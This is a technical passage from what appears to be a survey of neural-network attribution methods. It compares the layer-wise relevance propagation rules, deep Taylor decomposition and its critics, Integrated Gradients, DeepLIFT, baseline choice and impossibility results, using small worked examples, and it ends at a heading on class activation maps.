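If a neuron has input activations (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1) and no bias, its inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1, so its activation is 2. Dividing a relevance of 2 in proportion to the absolute size of these contributions would give the inputs 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total is correct, but the third input gets a positive score although it lowered the neuron's activation. Bach and colleagues consider this kind of division unrealistic for many classification problems. They divide the relevance in proportion to the signed contributions instead. This is the 0-rule, which the other rules modify. In the table, a superscript plus means that negative values are set to zero, and a superscript minus means that positive values are.

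| Rule | Relevance passed from k to j | Scores in the example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zjk / zk · Rk | 2, 1, −1 | 2 |
| ε, with ε = 1 | zjk / (zk + ε·sign(zk)) · Rk | 1.33, 0.67, −0.67 | 1.33 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | aj(wjk + γ·w⁺jk) / Σi ai(wik + γ·w⁺ik) · Rk | 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 | 2 |
| z-plus | z⁺jk / Σi z⁺ik · Rk | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 2 |
| α-β, with α = 2, β = 1 | (α·z⁺jk / Σi z⁺ik − β·z⁻jk / Σi z⁻ik) · Rk | 2.67, 1.33, −2 | 2 |

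Setting ε to 1 raises the denominator from 2 to 3, so every score, and therefore the total relevance, shrinks by a third. With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The contributions become 4, 2 and −1, which sum to 5, and the first input gets four fifths of the relevance. The z-plus rule divides all the relevance between the two supporting inputs. The α-β rule gives those two inputs twice the neuron's relevance and offsets the excess by giving the third input −2.

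A tutorial from TU Berlin expresses the 0, ε and γ rules as a single formula, in which the user chooses only ε and a function that transforms the weights. This makes it easy to switch rules and to publish a map without saying which rule produced it.

### The case for each rule

The 0-rule follows the forward computation most closely. Koenen and Wright (2023) note in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, so it shares the gradient's roughness. When contributions nearly cancel, the rule can assign large relevances of opposite sign. If the third weight in the example were −2.99, the neuron's activation would be only 0.01. A later weight of 100 could turn that into an output of 1, which the 0-rule would divide into relevances of 200, 100 and −299.

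The ε-rule limits such scores. With ε = 0.1, this neuron's scores fall to 18.2, 9.1 and −27.2, but 91% of the relevance is lost. The original neuron, whose total input is 2, would lose only 5% at the same setting. The ε-rule therefore greatly reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel and leaves the others almost unchanged, which is a reasonable way to remove noise. Because the loss differs between neurons, it can also change the ranking of features. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) distinguishes rules like ε from rules that multiply the total by the same constant throughout a layer and so preserve the ranking.

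The γ-rule shrinks the same neuron's scores without losing relevance. With γ = 1, the scores are 1.33, 0.66 and −0.99, which sum to 1. However, the rule favors supporting evidence, and it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows.

The z-plus rule has no setting to tune and cannot produce large scores that cancel each other out, but it does not show evidence against a class. Bach and colleagues used a Taylor expansion of the whole network to explain a digit classifier's score for "3" on a handwritten 5. The upper left stroke, which a 3 usually lacks, received negative scores that a map made only with z-plus could not show.

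The z-plus rule can also give relevance to an input that has no effect. Suppose two hidden units both copy x1, a third copies x2, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x2. At (1, 1), the 0-rule gives x1 a score of 1 − 1 = 0, while z-plus discards the negative path and gives x1 and x2 one half each. Sarpong and Commey list it as a general weakness of LRP that some rules give nonzero relevance to a feature the function ignores.

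The α-β rule lets the user set the weight of negative evidence, regardless of how much negative evidence there is. If the third weight in the example were −0.01, the neuron's activation would be 2.99, and with α = 2 and β = 1, a relevance of 2.99 would still give the third input −2.99. If the third weight were zero, the negative fraction would be 0/0, and a program that sets this fraction to zero would pass back twice the neuron's relevance. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the α-β rule was unstable on data with many zeros, such as categories coded as a single 1 among zeros, and uses what it calls an ε-stabilised rule instead. That rule keeps only positive contributions, so it is z-plus with a tiny ε in the denominator.

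Copying α-β settings between papers can also cause errors because the sign convention varies. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, while *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses a minus sign and α − β = 1. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 in the plus-sign formula would give the third input +2 and triple the total relevance. Even α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation, gives the example neuron's inputs 0.67, 0.33 and 1, so the opposing input scores highest.

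### Relevance that goes to the bias

A bias adds to a neuron's activation but doesn't come from any input. If the example neuron had a bias of 2, its activation would be 4. With a relevance of 4, the 0-rule would give the inputs 2, 1 and −1, and the remaining 2 would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, the neuron would have a relevance of 1, but its inputs would receive 2 in total.

Sarpong and Commey say that LRP conserves relevance by construction and therefore satisfies completeness. This is true only if the total includes the biases' relevance or the program gives that relevance to the inputs. *EVO-LRP* leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs share the full relevance of 4 as 4, 2 and −2. Bach and colleagues suggest giving the bias's relevance to the inputs if necessary, and they divide it equally among them for a simple linear classifier.

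Dividing each bias's relevance equally among the neuron's inputs can reverse the ranking of the input features. The small network from the first section, f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), outputs 0.6 at (0.2, 0.4). If the biases keep their relevance, the 0-rule gives the inputs 0.2 and 0.4, as one would hope. Equal division gives them 0.45 and 0.15, which still add up to 0.6 but rank x1 above x2. Leaving relevance on the biases also has a drawback. At (1, 1), the output bias keeps all of it, so the map is as blank as the gradient map. It is still safer to leave the relevance on the biases and report how much they hold, so that readers can see when the inputs account for little of the score.

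### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners rarely use one rule throughout a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a typical combination for a tissue classifier, with the ε rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected classification layer and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have produced maps more faithful to the model than any single rule.

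The 0 and ε rules suit the last layers because those layers combine evidence for and against each class, and these rules preserve the signs of the contributions. In the convolutional layers below, many filters respond to overlapping patches and their contributions partly cancel. There the 0-rule produces speckle, which the γ, z-plus and α-β rules reduce. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* similarly reports that ε has worked well for text, while γ and α-β have worked better on convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey, however, place γ in the upper layers of deep classifiers.

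The pixels usually need a rule of their own. Under the 0 and z-plus rules, an input of zero always gets zero relevance, so a black pixel coded as 0 can never count. The zB-rule uses the lowest and highest permitted pixel values, l and h, and replaces each contribution with

zjk − l·w⁺jk − h·w⁻jk.

If pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with weight −1 now contributes 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. This contribution is positive because a white pixel would have lowered the neuron's activation.

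A poor choice of rule or parameter often leaves visible signs in the map. Using the 0-rule in every layer of a deep image classifier tends to give a grainy map with strong red and blue pixels side by side. Too large an ε leaves a few isolated spots whose sum is far below the target score. Too large a β produces solid blue areas even where the evidence against the class is slight. With z-plus in every layer, the map is smooth, has no blue and may barely change when the user selects another class, a problem examined in later tests. Adding up the scores and computing a second map for a rival class will expose several of these faults, but passing both checks doesn't show that the division is right.

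### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive such rules from calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus its slope times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called a root point, the slope terms account for the whole output and serve as the scores. The root point is the baseline, and ideally it resembles the input but lacks the object, such as a photograph of a street with the building blurred out.

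Finding a root point for a whole image classifier requires a slow search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately. For an active neuron the slope with respect to input j is wjk, so the score is

Rj = wjk·(aj − ãj),

where ãj is the value of input j at the root point. The example neuron's output is zero wherever the first two inputs sum to the third, and each choice of such a point gives a different rule. The table adds the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

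| Rule | Expansion point | Neuron's output there | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2, 1, −1 |
| γ = 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 |
| z-plus | (0.67, 0.33, 1) | 0 | 1.33, 0.67, 0 |
| w² | (1.33, 0.33, 1.67) | 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| ε = 1 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67, −0.67 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | (−0.67, −0.33, −1) | 0 | 2.67, 1.33, −2 |

The expansion points show what "absent" means under each rule. The 0-rule removes all three inputs. The z-plus rule lowers the supporting inputs just far enough to switch the neuron off and leaves the opposing input unchanged. The w²-rule moves to the nearest root point, which involves raising the third input. At the ε-rule's expansion point, the neuron still outputs 0.67, which equals the relevance the rule loses. The α-β point consists of negative activations, which a preceding ReLU layer could never produce. This is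 consistent with *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which notes that the α-β rule has a deep Taylor derivation only for α = 1 and β = 0, where it coincides with z-plus.

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. Montavon and colleagues assume that this relevance equals the neuron's activation times a positive factor that hardly changes with the activations below. They treat the factor as constant, so it cancels out of the formulas and the same rules apply at every depth. The derivation also requires biases of zero or less, so that the neuron's output is zero when all its inputs are zero. In existing networks, they treat each positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance.

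One test of deep Taylor decomposition used pairs of handwritten digits, in which a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root point lost a large fraction of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved all of it. At the pixels, the w²-rule gave blurred maps that did not line up well with the strokes, and the zB-rule gave blurred but well-aligned ones. On photographs, with the zB-rule at the pixels and the z-plus rule everywhere else, the maps for two large classifiers covered whole objects. But for sheep against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance fell on the background. Conservation can be checked by arithmetic, but alignment and coverage were judged by eye, and those judgments are weak evidence of whether the networks used those pixels.

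### The objection that the root points are arbitrary

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory cannot support the trust users have placed in it. They first object that it does not determine which root point to use. Montavon and colleagues had matched rules to the permitted range of the inputs, but several rules suit the same range. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, later recommended using different rules for different layers. Sixt and Landgraf find the paper's criteria for choosing them vague, and quote its advice to ask users which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

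A second complaint is that the expansion may be invalid. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies on the same linear piece as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root point may lie. They also computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained network with three layers of ten units. For every rule they tested, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay on another piece. Some gave the same network output as the input, so they cannot explain that output. These results refute a general guarantee, but they do not show how often the failure occurs in trained classifiers. Larger networks probably do worse, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

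The most damaging argument concerns root points that move with the input. Suppose a hidden unit has activation 2 and the root point assigns it 0.5. Its relevance is then proportional to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Propagating relevance one layer down requires the rate at which this difference changes with the activation. If the root value stays at 0.5, the rate is 1. If the recipe for choosing root points raises that value by three units for every unit of activation, the rate is 1 − 3 = −2, and the scores in the layers below change sign. Both recipes give the same root point for this image, and the theory allows both. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable recipe can justify any explanation. If the root points instead stay fixed near the input, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is the kind of unstable quantity it was meant to replace.

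The argument shows that deep Taylor decomposition does not prove LRP's maps correct. It is less damaging to the rules as implemented in software, because the standard rules do not use this freedom. They treat the factor from the layers above as constant, and they conserve relevance whether or not the Taylor derivation holds. But they lose a reason, independent of how the maps look, to prefer z-plus to γ, or γ = 1 to γ = 0.1.

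LRP's developers conceded part of this from the start. Montavon and colleagues observe that spreading the score evenly over all pixels and giving it all to the first pixel are both conservative and produce no negative scores. They accept that the other properties of a good map must come implicitly from the choice of algorithm. Their later defence has been mainly empirical. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), co-authored by the LRP developer Wojciech Samek, tested the rules on artificial scenes with known target objects, and z-plus located those objects well. Good localisation is evidence for a rule on that task, but it doesn't show which root point is right.

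*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) expands the whole network once rather than layer by layer, includes higher-order terms, and states the baseline explicitly. One of its three principles for a good attribution is an unbiased choice of baseline, and methods that satisfied more of the principles performed better in its tests on digits and photographs. Sixt and Landgraf point out that, with smooth activation functions, repeating the expansion at each layer produces derivatives of increasingly high order. A single expansion avoids this problem.

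### Recent work on choosing the rule and its baseline

Newer papers tend to treat the rule as a modelling decision. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes LRP as a method with an implicit baseline and asks users to justify the rule for each layer. According to the summary in *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), Li, Liang and Zheng (2025) find that existing rules correspond to baselines that disregard either the network's weights or the input's features. Their method, WB-LRP, uses a baseline that depends on the weights. The expansion points above partly support their finding. The 0-rule's point is zero whatever the weights are, and the w²-rule distributes relevance according to the weights alone, but the z-plus point depends on both the activations and the signs of the weights.

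*HiLRP* extends LRP to several kinds of vision transformer and measures how much the choice of γ matters. On two of the networks, relevance was conserved at every setting and γ changed only the appearance of the map. On a third, EfficientViT-B2, relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero and recovered only at the largest setting tested. In every network, the location of the highlighted evidence depended on γ, and the paper acknowledges that the theory does not determine its value. The pixel scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit, a shortfall the paper attributes to the γ-rule in the first layers. Since the γ formula conserves relevance when there is no bias, the treatment of biases or stabilising terms probably also contributes.

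One response is to tune the rules automatically. *EVO-LRP* searches for good settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which spares the user the trial and error that *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes as the main drawback of the modified rules. But the result can only be as good as the score that the search optimises. A simpler precaution is to vary the rule and keep everything else fixed, as *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does with the ε, z-plus, γ and α-β rules on a single trained model. The value of ε is also worth testing this way. The tissue study used 1, which would lose a third of the relevance on the example neuron, while the CLEVR-XAI study used 0.001, which would lose 0.05%.

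## Combining sensitivity and decomposition

LRP divides the target score layer by layer, under a rule that the user has to choose. Shares can also come from the gradient. A partial derivative measures how much the target score changes per unit of a feature, so multiplying it by the feature's distance from its baseline gives an amount of target score:

Ri = (xi − x′i) · (slope of f with respect to xi).

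Gradient × input uses the slope at the input and a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a reasonable starting point because practitioners already debug linear models by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. It works as long as the slope at the input is typical of the slopes between the baseline and the input. On the small network from the first section, f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), this condition holds at (0.3, 0.3) but not at (1, 1), where both scores are zero.

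### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the images along the way show the photograph getting brighter. On the small network, the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (α, α), and the hidden unit is on for the first half of the line, where 1 − 2α is positive. Both derivatives are 1 there and 0 afterwards, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

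The scores add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. Completeness holds for any network because f changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi over all features. Integrating that rate from x′ to x gives f(x) − f(x′).

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. Their formula evaluates the gradient at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. On the small network, 20 steps give each input 0.45, for a total of 0.90, and 100 steps give a total of 0.98. Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step gives a total of exactly 1 with 20 steps.

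Sundararajan and colleagues used the scores to find faults in two networks. In one that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs. They also found that a question classifier used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

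Their main argument for the method is axiomatic. Besides completeness, they want an attribution method to have these properties:

- Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function ignores scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their layers are arranged.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

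Integrating the gradient along any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input satisfies all of these properties. The straight line is the only single path that also always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Sarpong and Commey describe it as the most widely used choice.

The uniqueness result does not cover averages over several paths. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, satisfies the same axioms. It changes the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input, whereas the Shapley value attributes one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that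 preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, so the axioms narrow the choice of method but do not determine it.

### Replacing the derivative at each nonlinearity

DeepLIFT gets similar scores from a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records what each unit receives and outputs. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each activation function with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in what it receives. In the small network, the hidden unit receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input, so its output falls from 1 to 0 and the ratio is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its baseline by 1, and the weights into and out of the unit are both −1, so each input scores 1 · (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5.

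Ancona and colleagues showed that several methods follow this pattern. Let φ be the activation function and z its input. The ordinary gradient is a sum over all paths from a feature to the output, where each term is the product of the weights and the derivatives φ′(z) along the path. Their modified chain rule keeps the weights but replaces φ′(z) with another factor. Multiplying the modified gradient by xi − x′i gives the score. In the table, z′ is the value of z at the baseline.

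| Method | Factor at each activation function | Factor at the hidden unit | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | 0 | 0, 0 |
| ε-LRP, with a tiny ε | φ(z) / z | 0 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′) | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The entry for ε-LRP needs a proof, since the definition of LRP contains no gradient. Suppose that every unit k in some layer has relevance Rk = ak·Gk, where ak = φ(zk) is its activation and Gk is the modified gradient of the target score with respect to ak. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the target score and G is 1. If ε is small enough to ignore, the rule passes to unit j in the layer below

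Rj = Σk (aj·wjk / zk) · ak·Gk = aj · Σk wjk · (φ(zk)/zk) · Gk = aj·Gj.

The relevance has the same form in the lower layer, so repeating the step down to the pixels gives xi·Gi. For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP is therefore gradient × input.

In such a network, the remaining differences come from the biases. Without biases, scaling the input by α scales every z by α, so no unit switches on or off between a zero baseline and the input. The slope is therefore constant along the line between them, and gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same scores. The small network's scores differ because it has a bias of 1 in the hidden unit and another at the output.

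The equivalence does not hold for other activation functions. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), equals 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio φ(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while the slope is 0.25 at both points. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features in sigmoid networks and gave no meaningful map. The tanh function passes through zero, so the ratio is its average slope between 0 and z and stays moderate. At z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07. In a tanh network without biases, ε-LRP differs from gradient × input but equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

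DeepLIFT in this form fails when a network multiplies activations, as the gates of LSTM recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(0, x1 − 1) · max(0, x2). At (3, 2), with a zero baseline, the output is 4. DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 4 because it credits each factor with the whole product, whereas Integrated Gradients gives them 2.67 and 1.33. In their experiments on networks without such products, the two methods usually agreed closely, so DeepLIFT can serve as a substitute for Integrated Gradients that needs less computation.

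DeepLIFT also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)).

At (3, 1), both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP's scores also differ between the networks, but this depends on how LRP treats the biases. If its denominators exclude the biases, its scores match DeepLIFT's. If the biases are included and keep their share of the relevance, ε-LRP reduces to gradient × input and gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

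### Giving the biases a share

FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, gives each bias its own score. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ xi·∂f/∂xi + Σ b·∂f/∂b,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. The formula is exact because, once it is fixed which units are on, the output is a sum of terms that each start at an input or at a bias. At (0.3, 0.3) on the small network, the inputs get 0.3 each, the hidden bias −1 and the output bias 1, which add up to 0.6. At (1, 1) the output bias gets the entire output, as it does under LRP's 0-rule, and the inputs still have no share.

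Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that the input scores of a complete method cannot depend only on the weights of a piecewise linear model, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result. For example, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) lie on the same linear piece of the small network, so scores based only on the weights would be identical at both, but the outputs are 0.2 and 0.6. Any decomposition over the inputs therefore has to use their values, and multiplying by xi − x′i does this.

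### Choosing the baseline

The same multiplication makes the choice of baseline the main practical decision. Deng and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the map favours white pixels even when the object is black.

The colour that a zero baseline represents depends on how the images are scaled. Ancona and colleagues scaled theirs from −1 to 1, so their zero baseline was mid-grey. On a handwritten 0, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty black space inside the digit, which could not have happened with a black baseline.

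In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues showed that attributions can depend on how pixel values are coded. They added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the outputs and gradients the same. Gradient × input still gave a different map. The Integrated Gradients map also changed when the baseline stayed at zero, but not when the baseline was the black image in each coding.

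In the small network, the effect can reverse the sign of a score. If u = x − 1 is the new input, a value of 0.3 becomes −0.7. The slope is still 1, so gradient × input falls from 0.3 to −0.7, and a feature that supports the output seems to oppose it. Moving the baseline from 0 to −1 restores the score of 0.3.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a target score near zero and no recognisable content. The score alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", and traces of that picture could then appear in the attribution map. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit.

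Deng and colleagues want the baseline to differ from the input by about the same amount in every feature and to produce a considerably lower output. These aims conflict. Adding the same constant to every pixel achieves the first, but they observe that it usually leaves the output unchanged, so there is no change in output to divide among the features.

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, instead of relying on one. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score, because it differs from most of its baselines. To save time, programs can sample one random point on the line between each baseline and the input instead of computing every integral. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

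The scores now explain how far an output is from the average output over the baselines. Suppose the baselines for the small network are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in equal numbers. The network outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the others, so the average is 0.75. At (1, 1), each input's score drops from 0.5 to 0.125, and the total is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This suits questions such as why a patient's predicted risk is unusually high, but there is little to explain when an input resembles the average case.

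For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a baseline close to a counterfactual, meaning a comparable case with a different prediction. Under smoothness assumptions, it proves that an upper bound on Integrated Gradients' error shrinks as the baseline approaches the ideal counterfactual. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The proof also assumes that the scores from the ideal counterfactual are correct.

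### How much of the picture comes from the image

Researchers first proposed gradient × input to make maps sharper, but Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the original image. If the gradient were the same at every pixel, the product would be a copy of the photograph. Even if the gradient were pure noise, the product would show outlines, because the noise would be nine times as strong where pixels have the value 0.9 as where they have the value 0.1.

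Displaying an attribution map can add the photograph's pixel values a second time. Sundararajan and colleagues drew their maps for photographs by scaling the image's own pixels by the scores, so a black pixel stays black whatever its score. This makes both Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps look more like the object, but it probably does not explain why Integrated Gradients looked better in their comparison, because both contain the pixel values. A simple check is to plot the average slope without the factor xi − x′i next to the finished map. If the object appears only after the multiplication, its outline comes from the image and is not evidence of what the network used.

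### Interactions and the Taylor accounts

Methods that use the same baseline can still disagree about interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Deng and colleagues compare fourteen methods by expanding f(x) − f(x′) as a Taylor series around the input. Each first-order term is a feature's slope times its distance from the baseline. Higher-order terms that involve one feature describe how its effect curves, and those that involve several features describe the interaction between those features.

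The function x1²·x2 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline and an output of 1, shows how four of the methods treat these terms:

| Method | Terms included | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | First-order | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion of one feature | First-order and the feature's own higher-order terms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | All, with interactions divided in proportion to the exponents | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
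| Shapley value | All, with interactions divided equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides attribution within each layer the same way Integrated Gradients does for the whole network. The attributions in the last two rows are both complete, and the function itself does not make either one the correct attribution.

The series requires a smooth function, and a ReLU network is not smooth. At (1, 1) on the small network, derivatives of every order are zero, so the series gives no difference from the baseline, but the true difference is 1. Deng and colleagues suggest analysing a version of the network that uses softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, as a guide to the original.

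Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use a Taylor expansion to show that the axioms tightly constrain attributions for nearly linear models. For any method that is complete and linear and gives zero to features the function ignores, the scores equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the function, this remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the function's greatest curvature. They suggest that known weaknesses of gradient × input, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector, may therefore carry over to all these methods.

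The bound is less of a concern for image classifiers because it allows a very large remainder. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 features, and the curvature at the bend of a ReLU is unlimited. On the small network at (1, 1), the remainder makes up the entire score of Integrated Gradients.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace most disagreement between methods to their baselines. They trained networks on synthetic tabular data with known feature effects. One feature had a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2, so its average score should be 2 with a zero baseline and 0 with a baseline at the mean. Changing the baseline shifts all the scores of such a feature by the same amount, so they still rise and fall together across cases, but the ranking of features within one case can change completely.

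In the simulations, most decomposition methods correlated well with the true effects once continuous features were centred and categories were coded as columns of zeros and ones. Gradient × input did worse on nonlinear effects, and LRP's α-β rule was unreliable. Plain gradients were poor estimates of each feature's share of the prediction, but they were very good at separating important features from unimportant ones.

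However, the design favours the conclusion about baselines because the true effects were additive. For an additive function, any complete and linear method must assign each feature its effect at the input minus its effect at the baseline, so such methods can disagree only if their baselines differ. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they did not study interactions or correlated features, both of which are common in photographs.

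### What a share cannot predict

It is unsafe to infer from a positive share that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a zero share that changing it would do nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. They cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values near zero to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of survival.

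The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ, for example that it rises or that it falls. Whatever rule the user adopts, in the worst case

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already reaches 1. Linear here means that if f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

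The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some of the baseline's values lie outside the interval of ±δ around that value. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

For example, if a model f has one input feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0).

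| Function | Behaviour near 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: x | Rises | 1 |
| B: 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | Falls | 1 |
| C: 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | Rises | 0 |

A and B have the same score but move in opposite directions. A and C have different scores, even though they are identical from 0.5 upwards. All three scores are correct as decompositions, because each equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. They don't measure the slope at 1, which is a sensitivity.

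A worst-case theorem doesn't show that trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would make the output vary by more than the 80th percentile of a comparison sample. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost all tests. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test treated single pixels as features, so it is weak evidence about whether an attribution map can identify an important region.

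Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients avoid the problem for sufficiently small changes, but how small depends on the model, since a function can be flat at the input and start to rise just beyond it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Gradients are uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, but become informative once its slope and curvature are limited. On this account, the difficulty comes more from the model's complexity than from the axioms, and an attribution map is more useful when there is evidence that the function is smooth around the input.

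In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem does not apply to their method, which learns an order of importance for the internal components of a language model. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the order unchanged, so completeness does not constrain it. They also train the order directly on the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Being outside the theorem's scope does not guarantee that the method works, so the evidence for it has to come from its test results.

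For questions about a few features, the most dependable remedy is to change them and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed when the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature. To detect an effect of at least ε within a range of δ, n random trials succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, a detection rate above 90% is estimated to require roughly 20,000 trials. Direct testing needs few trials for one suspicious feature, such as a single measurement in a table, but quickly becomes impractical for groups of pixels whose combined effect is unknown.

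## Locating the evidence with class activation maps

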